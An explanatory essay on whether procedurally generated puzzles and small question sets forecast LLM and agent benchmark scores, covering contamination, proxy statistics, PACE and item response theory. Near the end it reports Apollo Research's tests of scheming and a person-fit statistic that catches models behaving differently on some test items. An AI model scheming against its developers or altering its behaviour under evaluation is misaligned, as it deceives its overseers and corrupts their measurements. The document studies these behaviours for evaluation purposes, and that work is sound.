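In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used generated puzzles to argue that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. They used Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of checkers have to swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

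"The Illusion of Thinking" tested five reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving each model 25 attempts at every puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made little difference.

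In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. His clearest objection concerned River Crossing, where six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people. The Apple team had still counted models as failing when they didn't find a solution. Running a solver on the puzzles before testing the models would have revealed the problem. The revised version of the Apple paper leaves these puzzles out, and the team replies that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

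Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or stopped early to avoid running out. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens (small pieces of text), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. He acknowledged that the collapse came well below 12 disks, but cited a model's written statement that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues answered that models usually made their first wrong move early. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and stopping early can't explain an illegal move at that point.

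Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain failures on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more. But it easily solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. Five pairs with a boat for three was the hardest solvable version they tried, because it leaves few ways to cross without breaking the rules. The number of moves is therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty within Tower of Hanoi, but a poor one within River Crossing or for comparing the two puzzles.

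In another experiment, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Their accuracy was very high, though he ran only a few trials. The program is a well-known textbook exercise, and writing it requires knowing the method but not keeping track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the program despite having failed the longer puzzles in the Apple study, so it did not need to carry out the moves reliably to write a program that does. Both results can be right, since a model may know a procedure and still fail to carry it out hundreds of times.

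The finding that supplying an algorithm didn't help is weaker for Checkers Jumping than for Tower of Hanoi. The algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied for Checkers Jumping tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so the model still had to search. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing execution alone. Its models had to give the first few moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, using a supplied rule for which disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1, whose position gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, even though all the puzzles had ten disks and the models didn't need to find the method.

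*LEAD* (2026) also supplies the best strategy but makes the model write out the position after every move. The written positions show whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

Newer models do better on related puzzles, but not perfectly. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (Hao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Tower of London, in which they must find the shortest way to rearrange three coloured beads on pegs that can hold three, two and one beads. On 100 puzzles that took at most eight moves, GPT-5 scored 91%, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning 79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning 57%. The answers are too short for length to explain the failures, but some models may have found a valid route that wasn't the shortest.

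GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models. In Kelly and colleagues' November 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra almost never failed short mathematical and algorithmic tasks. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported was real for the models they tested, at least on Tower of Hanoi, but it isn't evidence of a permanent limit. It also doesn't show that those models would fail at complex work, because the study didn't compare puzzle scores with performance on such work.

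### Three kinds of contamination

The most familiar kind of contamination is a model memorising particular questions and their answers. A generator can prevent this if it can produce a very large number of questions and evaluators draw new ones for each test. RELIC meets the first condition because it can generate an enormous number of grammars and strings. But Petty and colleagues also released a fixed set of questions, as did Fujisawa and colleagues, and a model can memorise these.

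Some generators can produce surprisingly few distinct questions. If the starting and target pegs are fixed, there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, whatever the seed. *A model of errors in transformers* labels the disks in random order, which gives about 3.6 million versions. Tower of London has only 36 arrangements of the beads, so there are at most 1,260 combinations of a start and a different goal. In Reasoning Gym's easy settings, the numbers to factorise run from 2 to 1,000, so there are 999 questions. A test with so few possibilities will repeat questions if it generates enough of them, so Stojanovski and colleagues' claim that no two generated instances are identical can't hold for it.

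A model can also train on other questions from the same generator. It may then never have seen the test questions but has practised on thousands like them. Developers can easily do this with Reasoning Gym, which is public and meant for training.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so the model can't have memorised more than a tiny fraction. It solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, but failed on a board one move from being solved and on one that was already solved.

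Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training examples probably included none. Testing the model on boards outside the usual range showed that it hadn't mastered the puzzle, although a test with new boards from the same generator would have suggested that it had. Evaluators who suspect that a developer has trained on a generator can try settings that the training data probably didn't cover, including unusually easy ones.

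But training on a generator's questions doesn't always raise scores. Petty and colleagues trained two small Gemma 3 models on RELIC questions with their correct answers and found no significant improvement. A later section discusses whether such training helps with other tasks.

The third kind of contamination is familiarity with the type of task. A model asked to sort a new list of numbers has already read many explanations of sorting. Petty and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't control for this. Their grammars are new, but checking whether a grammar produces a string is a standard problem in computer science. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that familiarity also explains why models got through about 100 moves of Tower of Hanoi but only about four of River Crossing, since large River Crossing puzzles are probably rarer on the web.

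Drawing fresh questions can't prevent training on the generator or familiarity with the task type. Familiarity isn't a problem if the evaluator only wants to know whether a model can sort lists, because practice is a legitimate way to learn to sort. But if sorting stands in for the ability to follow unfamiliar instructions, practice makes the model look better at following them than it is. Practice can also distort model rankings, because developers don't all train on the same tasks.

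### When the target is contaminated

An uncontaminated proxy test is of limited use if models have already seen the answers to the test it is meant to predict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports this problem with the set of 500 software bugs described in the first section. The bugs and their fixes come from public code repositories, which many AI developers use as training data.

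OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each bug for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal what they remembered. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some bugs. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one bug when given only its identification number. OpenAI also says models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds to their scores.

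Faulty tests make the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed 138 bug-fixing tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most 83.6% on the benchmark, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered a required detail from the software's release notes. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore partly reflect better recall of the repositories.

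OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Models questioned in the same way about SWE-bench Pro also showed some contamination, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

Contamination of the target test can raise or lower the measured correlation. Suppose four models score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a proxy test and would get the same scores on the target, for a correlation of 1. If the second model has seen some of the target's answers and gains 30 points there, the correlation drops to 0.83, and the proxy looks worse than it is.

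If the same model's training data includes answers to both tests, the correlation can rise instead. Suppose four models score 40%, 40%, 60% and 60% on the proxy and 40%, 60%, 40% and 60% on the target, so the correlation is 0. Adding 30 points to both of the fourth model's scores raises it to 0.76. Using freshly generated questions for the proxy would remove the fourth model's advantage on that test and lower the correlation to 0.37. The remaining correlation comes entirely from that model's inflated target score.

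## Do small generated tasks predict scores on agent benchmarks?

At a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Brown and colleagues presented the most direct attempt so far to forecast agent scores from small generated tests. They think long, realistic tasks are probably the best guide to an agent's general performance, but such tasks draw on many skills at once, so it is hard to predict when agents will succeed at them. Brown and colleagues therefore used agents' results on their tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability to forecast scores on SWE-bench, the larger set of repository bugs from which SWE-bench Verified comes.

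Scores on a test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three other tests correlated with SWE-bench at more than 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds. The forecasts of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars. Brown and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest testing more models on more generated tests.

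Even if the 0.95 figure holds up, it would show only that a small generated test can track performance on agent tasks, not that a test of rule-following can.

### How much a few models can show

The abstract doesn't give the number of models, and a correlation from a handful of models is imprecise even when it is high. Suppose there were ten. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to convert the correlation r to

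z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.95, z is 1.83, and with ten models the standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for z of 1.09 to 2.57. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.80 and 0.99.

| Models | Interval if r = 0.80 | Interval if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
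| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

With ten models, the two intervals overlap considerably, so it would be hard to tell whether the adaptability test is a better proxy than the other three. The formula also assumes that the models are independent. If the ten were five pairs of near-copies, the interval for the 0.95 correlation would start at about 0.42.

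Large error bars are expected with a sample this small. If the ten models' SWE-bench scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a line fitted to them with r = 0.95 gives a 95% forecast interval of ±16 points for a new model with an average proxy score, and ±19 points for one whose proxy score is two standard deviations above average. The proxy helps, because the interval would be ±47 points without it, but a forecast that spans 32 points may still not be very useful, even when it is correct.

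A forecast of ±16 points is too imprecise to rank some current agents. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) describes an experiment by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra in which six coding agents all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified. When the same agents had to write programs in languages they had barely seen in training, their scores varied about 12 times as much.

### Mixing weak and strong models

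A high correlation can also come entirely from the gap between weak and strong models. Take these eight invented models, with scores in percent:

| Group | Proxy scores | Agent benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Four weak models | 10, 10, 20, 20 | 5, 15, 5, 15 |
| Four strong models | 70, 70, 80, 80 | 60, 70, 60, 70 |

Across all eight models the correlation is 0.97, but within each group it is exactly zero, so the proxy can't help choose between two strong models. An evaluator who wants to know whether adaptability matters for long tasks therefore has to look at the correlation among models of similar strength.

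### Picking the best of several proxies

Reporting the proxy with the highest correlation adds a further bias. If an evaluator tests ten models on 20 proxies unrelated to the target, the best proxy will typically correlate with the target at about 0.60 by luck. The adaptability result's correlation of 0.95 is well above that, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

Luck could still account for part of the 0.95 correlation, since it is the highest of at least four reported figures. Suppose that ten proxies each have a true correlation of 0.80 with the target and that their errors are otherwise unrelated. In a sample of ten models, the highest observed correlation will typically be about 0.93, but the same proxy's correlation would probably be near 0.80 on ten new models. The true value for the proxy with the 0.95 correlation is likewise probably somewhat lower.

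The remedy is to repeat the choice of proxy with each model held out, as Song and colleagues did when picking single-turn questions.

### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also borrowed from psychology. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they describe NeuroCognition, a benchmark from March 2026 that adapts three tests for people:

- *Raven's matrices*. The model sees a three-by-three grid with one cell missing and has to work out what belongs there. In the text version, a program fills the cells with strings that follow hidden rules, for example growing from three characters to five to seven along a row.
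- *Spatial working memory*. The model opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Each time it finds the token, another appears in a box that hasn't held one yet. The score is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses without an avoidable error, such as reopening a box known to be empty.
- *Wisconsin card sorting*. The model matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which of these counts. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning.

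The box and card tests take many turns, so they resemble agent work more than a single question does. The models had to use information from their earlier moves but did not have to memorise it, because they could see all of those moves.

Across the ten models tested, overall scores correlated at 0.86 with average scores on 11 standard benchmarks (95% interval 0.50 to 0.97, by the formula above). Only two of the 11, Terminal-Bench and τ-bench, are agent benchmarks, so the correlation is mainly evidence about general ability.

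Haznitrama and colleagues argue that the tests also measure abilities beyond the general one. To check this, they paired one version of each test with an outside benchmark meant to require the same ability:

| Test | Outside benchmark | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (hard, text) | Questions on long passages | 10 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Matrices (images) | ARC-AGI-2, abstract visual puzzles | 6 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.99 |
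| Cards (hard, text) | Switching between tasks | 10 | 0.24 | −0.46 to 0.76 |

The matrices seem to predict ARC-AGI-2 scores even though their correlation with the average of the standard benchmarks was only 0.09, but this result depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, while the other five models scored below 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.65, which is compatible with no relationship. The two weak correlations are just as uncertain. The tests might measure something distinct, or the sample might be too small to reveal a strong link.

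The factor analysis of 156 models can't settle this, because it covered ten standard benchmarks and none of the three new tests, but it does help in judging the proxies that Brown and colleagues built. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a loading of 0.94 on the single factor, and Terminal-Bench, a command-line agent benchmark, had a loading of 0.83. If that factor is all they share, they should correlate at 0.94 × 0.83 = 0.78. Science questions would then correlate with Terminal-Bench nearly as well as a proxy with a correlation just above 0.8, despite having no obvious connection with persistence or dexterity. So the general factor may explain the three weaker correlations with SWE-bench.

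NeuroCognition also shows that the choice of difficulty can make a task a poor proxy. Nine of the ten models had perfect scores on the easy text version of the box test, so that version could hardly rank them, while scores on the hard version ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. Random variation was also a problem. On the easy version with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

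### Mazes with a known shortest solution

A small test would be more informative if evaluators knew exactly how hard each instance was and could give partial credit. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) does both with mazes. An agent sees an overhead picture of the maze and tries to reach a goal. It can turn, move forward, and pick up or operate objects, but it isn't told what the keys, doors, switches and gates do. People and a language model designed the mazes, so the test isn't strictly procedurally generated. A program then found the shortest solution by searching every reachable combination of the agent's position, direction, keys and open doors or gates.

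The number of actions in the shortest solution measures the difficulty of a maze. The same program calculates how many actions remain when an agent stops, which gives a progress score:

progress = 1 − (actions remaining at the end / actions needed from the start).

An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and stops 10 actions away scores 0.75. The count includes fetching keys and operating switches, so an agent gets little credit for standing next to a goal behind a locked door.

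| Model | Mazes solved, of 50 | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 1 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0.45 |

Among the three older models, Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most mazes but made the least progress on average, so their ranking depends on the score used. No model solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch and a gate, so the models' solve counts differ only on the other 15. GPT-6 Astra solved four more of these than Claude Opus 5.5, but with so few mazes, that lead could be luck.

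Newer models also struggled with mazes for different reasons than older ones did. The length of the shortest solution explained 21% of the variance in progress for Claude Opus 4.8, but 2% for GPT-6 Astra and less than 1% for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer models could manage long routes but not unfamiliar mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, tried to pick up a switch 63 times and never operated one while standing on it, which is all that opening the gate requires. A forecast based on how older models handle longer mazes would therefore have missed the newer models' main obstacle.

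Models did much better when a text description accompanied each maze picture. In trial runs on 15 mazes outside the main test, three models succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts with the descriptions and 5 of 45 without them. The main test used pictures alone, so a low score could reflect trouble reading the image, trouble working out what a switch does, or both.

The study didn't compare maze scores with scores on any agent benchmark, so it supports none of the four claims. The mazes were built to find out why agents fail, and the study warns that this version doesn't rank the leading models. It does contribute a method to forecasting. Giving partial credit on tasks of known difficulty would let evaluators detect differences between agents that all fail to finish.

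### Supporting and conflicting results

No published study appears to have repeated Brown and colleagues' comparison, but several have tried something related. The study with the most similar outcome measure is *Before They Can Solve* (2026), which forecasts models' SWE-bench Verified scores after further training, using three tests that take few resources and are run before that training. One test measures how well a model predicts the decisive actions in recordings of agents at work, and in another the model chooses the right fix from several options. All three correlated strongly with the later scores, whether the recordings came from SWE-bench Verified or from another set of coding tasks. However, every comparison uses the same ten models. The tests also consist of pieces of real bug-fixing, so they take fewer resources than SWE-bench Verified but are not a simpler kind of task.

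Small samples make some other results look better than they are. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compares eight models' results in video games with their scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. A weighted sum of the five scores, fitted separately for each game, had a correlation of 0.93 with results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but only 0.25 with results in the number puzzle 2048. Each fit used five weights and a constant to describe only eight models, so random numbers in place of the five scores would typically reach a correlation of about 0.84. The published weights are all zero or positive, and if the method required this, random numbers would reach a lower correlation.

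Whether a simple task predicts complex performance can also depend on the complex task. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on dialogue games, such as Taboo, and on two large question benchmarks. Scores on a working-memory test correlated significantly with the games but not with the question benchmarks. With only eight models, though, one correlation can be significant and another not, even when they differ little. *APTBench* (2025) found mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks that included SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. One of its general benchmarks was BIG-Bench Hard, which contains procedural tasks such as tracking shuffled objects, so simple tests may not always correlate positively with agent benchmarks.

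The clearest negative result comes from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In May 2024 it built tests of abilities it thought a model would need in order to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers' aims. That December it published tests of scheming itself. Its paper *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets for 22 models, with 100 runs per test. Scores on the earlier tests explained little of the variation in the later scores. The easy versions of the earlier tests were somewhat useful for prediction, but the hard ones were useless or misleading, probably because they depended on a single unusual insight that even very capable models missed.

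Apollo Research also looked for a minimum score on the earlier tests below which no model did well on the later ones. Many of the thresholds it tried missed models that scored below them but still did well later, and most of the other thresholds were almost trivial. An evaluator who relied on a threshold that missed models for an early warning could have cleared a model that was already able to scheme.

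This result may not carry over to coding agents, because a model's score on a scheming test depends on its willingness to scheme as well as its ability. Scores on the earlier tests had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability, compared with only 0.41 for the scheming tests. A proxy that works mainly by tracking general ability will predict poorly when the target depends on something else.

### Fixing the proxies in advance

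The positive results are mostly about ranking models, and they support ranking only for models that differ widely in strength. Brown and colleagues also tried to forecast scores, but their error bars were too large to establish that scores can be predicted accurately enough to be useful. A correlation also doesn't show that competence on small generated tasks is necessary or sufficient for doing well on agent benchmarks.

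In a more decisive test, evaluators would publish their generators, difficulty settings, scaffold and forecasting formula before the models to be tested existed. When a new model came out, they would run the proxies and record a forecast before anyone saw its score on the agent benchmark. This would prevent them from choosing whichever proxy happened to fit. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) takes part of this approach by checking whether a set of benchmarks chosen using earlier models still works for models released afterwards.

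The forecasts would also need a baseline, and the obvious one is a model's general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or a plain average of benchmarks that are cheap to run. If a test of adaptability forecast agent scores no better than that baseline, there would be little reason to think that adaptability itself made the forecasts accurate.

Most importantly, the test should compare models of similar strength. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) shows one way to do this with 57 model configurations and nine benchmarks. It sets aside one benchmark, ranks the models by the other eight, and keeps pairs of recent, high-ranking models that are at most three places apart. It then checks whether the other benchmarks put each pair in the same order as the one set aside. Agreement was higher on six of the nine benchmarks when the forecast used eight others instead of four, but lower on two. Several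 proxies may therefore work better than one, though not for every target.

Testing whether a proxy can pick the better of two similar models would take many models. If the proxy is right 75% of the time, evaluators need about 30 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats random guessing. If it is right 65% of the time, they need about 85. Thirty pairs with no model in common require 60 models, and pairs that share a model provide less information.

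The agent benchmark also has to be sound. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it abandoned SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Broken tasks could make a model's score differ from a good forecast of its ability, and could put two similar models in the wrong order. Evaluators should remove broken tasks before they compare forecasts with results, because otherwise they could keep whichever tasks made their proxies look accurate.

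## Can cheap single-turn questions predict how a model will do as an agent?

Brown and colleagues built their proxy tests around traits that agents seem to need. In July 2026, Song and colleagues instead searched existing benchmarks for questions whose results track agent scores. They used these to build PACE, which forecasts agent scores from 100 questions.

They tried it on four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, whose bug reports include images; SWT-bench, in which the agent writes tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and other tools. The candidate questions came from 19 benchmarks that cover skills such as planning, coding, following instructions and reading images.

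### How PACE chooses its questions

For each agent benchmark, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Set one of the 14 models aside, and use only the other 13 until the last step.
2. For every question in the pool, calculate the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on it and their agent scores. The sign doesn't matter, so a question that the better agents tend to get wrong can count as a strong predictor.
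3. Calculate each question's *leverage*, which measures how much it contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
4. Fill part of the set of 100 with the questions that have the highest rank correlations, and the rest with those that have the highest product of rank correlation and leverage.
5. Fit one regression to each part, and take a weighted average of their two forecasts.
6. Forecast the score of the model set aside, and compare it with the real score.

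Leverage comes from a *singular value decomposition*, a close relative of principal component analysis. Put the results in a table X with one row per model and one column per question. The decomposition writes it as

X = UΣVᵀ,

where each column of V is a pattern of weights on the questions, U records how strongly each model shows each pattern, and Σ gives the patterns' sizes. Keeping only the largest patterns, the leverage of a question is the sum of its squared weights in them. This doesn't depend on the agent benchmark, so it favours questions that fit a broader pattern over ones that match 13 agent scores by accident.

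If every result in the pool of nearly 60,000 questions were a coin toss, about 87 questions would still divide the 13 models perfectly, with the best agents all passing and the rest all failing. About as many would show the reverse. Together, these questions could fill the whole set of 100 without helping to predict how a new model would do as an agent.

For comparison, Song and colleagues tried Lasso, a standard regression method that picks and weights questions in one step. It fitted the 14 models' scores to within 0.5 points, but its average error on models left out of the fitting was 5.7 points. PACE's error rose much less, from 2.9 to 3.8 points.

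The agent scores are noisy because each benchmark has only 102 to 500 tasks. Song and colleagues therefore redrew each benchmark's tasks at random 300 times, with repeats allowed, and fitted the regression to all the resulting scores. Without this step, the average rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

### Small errors and modest rankings

These are the results for models set aside:

| Agent benchmark | Mean absolute error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly |
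|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation. The 14 models score close together on it, so even a poor forecast can't be far off. Song and colleagues don't report the error from always guessing the average score, but we can estimate it. PACE's forecasts had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the real scores, which reduces the typical error by about a fifth, since √(1 − 0.61²) ≈ 0.79. Guessing the average of the other 13 models would therefore have an error of roughly 2.8 points. Lasso's error was also 2.8 points, with a rank correlation of just 0.15. PACE's error was about 0.7 points lower than both.

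The gain is larger across all four benchmarks. When Lasso used its strongest penalty on question weights, its forecasts had an average rank correlation of zero with the real scores and an average error of 7.5 points, about twice PACE's.

The share of pairs ordered correctly should also be compared with a guess based on the other 13 models' known results. Placing every new model in the middle of that list, without testing it, would get about 73% of pairs right, because models near the top beat most others and those near the bottom lose to most. Song and colleagues instead compare their 84% with the 50% expected from random guessing. Compared with 73%, PACE's 79% on SWE-bench Verified is a small gain, while its 90% on SWT-bench is a substantial one.

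All of these figures are uncertain because they are based on 14 models. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.22 to 0.89, so the ranking on SWE-bench Verified may not be worse than the others. Song and colleagues also used held-out models to tune the balance between the two parts of the question set. If they measured the final error on the same models, the reported error is slightly too low.

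Once the questions have been chosen, running them is much cheaper than running the agent benchmark. At Song and colleagues' estimated prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost about $595, whereas 100 single-turn questions usually cost a dollar or two. Matching PACE's accuracy by running the agent on a random sample of the benchmark's own tasks costs about 100 times as much as using PACE. But choosing the questions is expensive. Running one model through the entire pool costs about $890 at the same prices, and each of the 14 models also needs a full run on the agent benchmark.

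An evaluator has to repeat that work as models change. The strongest models in the sample were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models unlike those in the sample. All the agent scores came from one scaffold, OpenHands, so the forecasts may not hold for models run in a different scaffold.

### Why visual puzzles predict bug fixing

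The tasks in SWE-bench Verified contain only text, yet 63 of the 100 questions PACE chose for it came from two visual benchmarks. Of these, 34 came from VisualWebBench, which tests understanding of web pages, and 29 came from VisualPuzzles. Only seven of the 100 questions test writing code. For SWE-bench Multimodal, where images matter, PACE chose only 25 questions that involve images, compared with 65 for SWE-bench Verified.

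Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions didn't separate strong agents from weak ones. If every model can write a correct loop, a question about loops can't predict which ones will be better agents, even though an agent needs that skill to fix bugs. Visual puzzles do separate the models, but an agent doesn't need to solve them, or even to accept images, to fix a bug described in text.

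A task can predict a skill well without being part of that skill. PACE's results are evidence that it can forecast models' rankings and scores, but they don't show whether any procedural skill is necessary or sufficient for agent tasks. A procedural task that every current model passes would never be included in PACE's set of 100, even if agents depend on it heavily.

The visual questions may predict bug-fixing scores because models with more general ability are better at both solving puzzles and fixing bugs. But several of the 14 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, take only text as input, so the questions may also partly separate developers that had added image input from those that hadn't. That difference could correlate with bug-fixing scores among these 14 models but not in the next generation.

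Song and colleagues also treat the questions chosen for each agent benchmark as evidence of the abilities it requires. This is plausible for GAIA, where 37 questions came from a planning benchmark and 26 from one on following instructions. But the same reasoning would imply that fixing text-only bugs mainly requires visual understanding. The exact choice of questions also seems to matter little, since PACE did almost as well with 25 questions (an average error of 4.0 points and 84% of pairs correct) as with 100.

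Song and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private or replacing them regularly, because developers could raise a model's forecast by training it on visual puzzles.

The PACE paper doesn't compare its method with the obvious baseline, a model's plain average over the 19 benchmarks, although a similar average did fairly well in Zhu's held-out test.

### Predicting a benchmark from its own questions

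Forecasting is much easier when the questions come from the benchmark itself. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used results from more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard to reduce six single-turn benchmarks from 28,632 questions in total to 858, just under 3%. They dropped questions that nearly every model passed, fitted item response models to the rest, and kept the questions that best separated AI models at each level of ability.

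Scores on the 858 questions predicted a new model's score on each benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 points, and its average over all six with an error of 0.58 points. Careful selection helped less than one might expect. Because the questions overlap so much in what they measure, random subsets of 200 per benchmark usually gave errors below three points. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang et al., 2026) used only 50 of the 10,000 questions in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, and kept 95% of model rankings within a 5% shift.

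In these studies, the small test and the full one share their format, subject, grading and flaws. For example, if models have memorised part of a benchmark, a good subset will reproduce the inflated scores. PACE's larger errors are unsurprising because it predicts a different kind of work, using data from only 14 models.

An evaluator can save more by choosing different questions for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models. Their test then estimates a new model's ability after every answer and next asks the question with the most *information* at that ability,

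I = a²P(1 − P),

where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering it correctly. Information is highest when P is 50%. If the model would pass a question 95% of the time, it takes about five such questions to provide as much information as one at 50%, and at 99% it takes about 25. Simple tasks are therefore an inefficient way to measure a strong model's general ability, even when they measure the right thing.

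Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models at many points during their training. They used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, such as two tests of common sense. The table gives the average distance between predicted and true rank:

| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
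| Random questions, scored by estimated ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Adaptive questions, scored by estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions did almost as well as 500 random ones scored in the usual way. Part of the benefit probably comes from avoiding faulty questions. When each test had 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, the adaptive method picked a mislabelled question about once in 100 tests, while random selection picked one in most tests.

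The method works less well for models stronger than those in the original data. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty score, so their scores don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tools to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions were enough to produce model rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full results. They also estimated the full scores with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. The advantage faded as tests got longer, and at 50 questions random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

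The benchmarks didn't all measure the same safety ability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests correlated at about −0.7 with scores on two that reward refusal. A proxy for one of these benchmarks could therefore rank models in almost the reverse of their order on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that even if a short test reproduces a benchmark's results, the benchmark itself may not predict how safely a model behaves in use.

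An unusual number of order violations can also be a sign that a model isn't taking a test in its normal way. A model with many of them has an improbable pattern of results for its overall ability, and a *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable. The team instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, either on every item or only on some. With a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the statistic flagged at least 80% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability.

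### Separating the model from its scaffold

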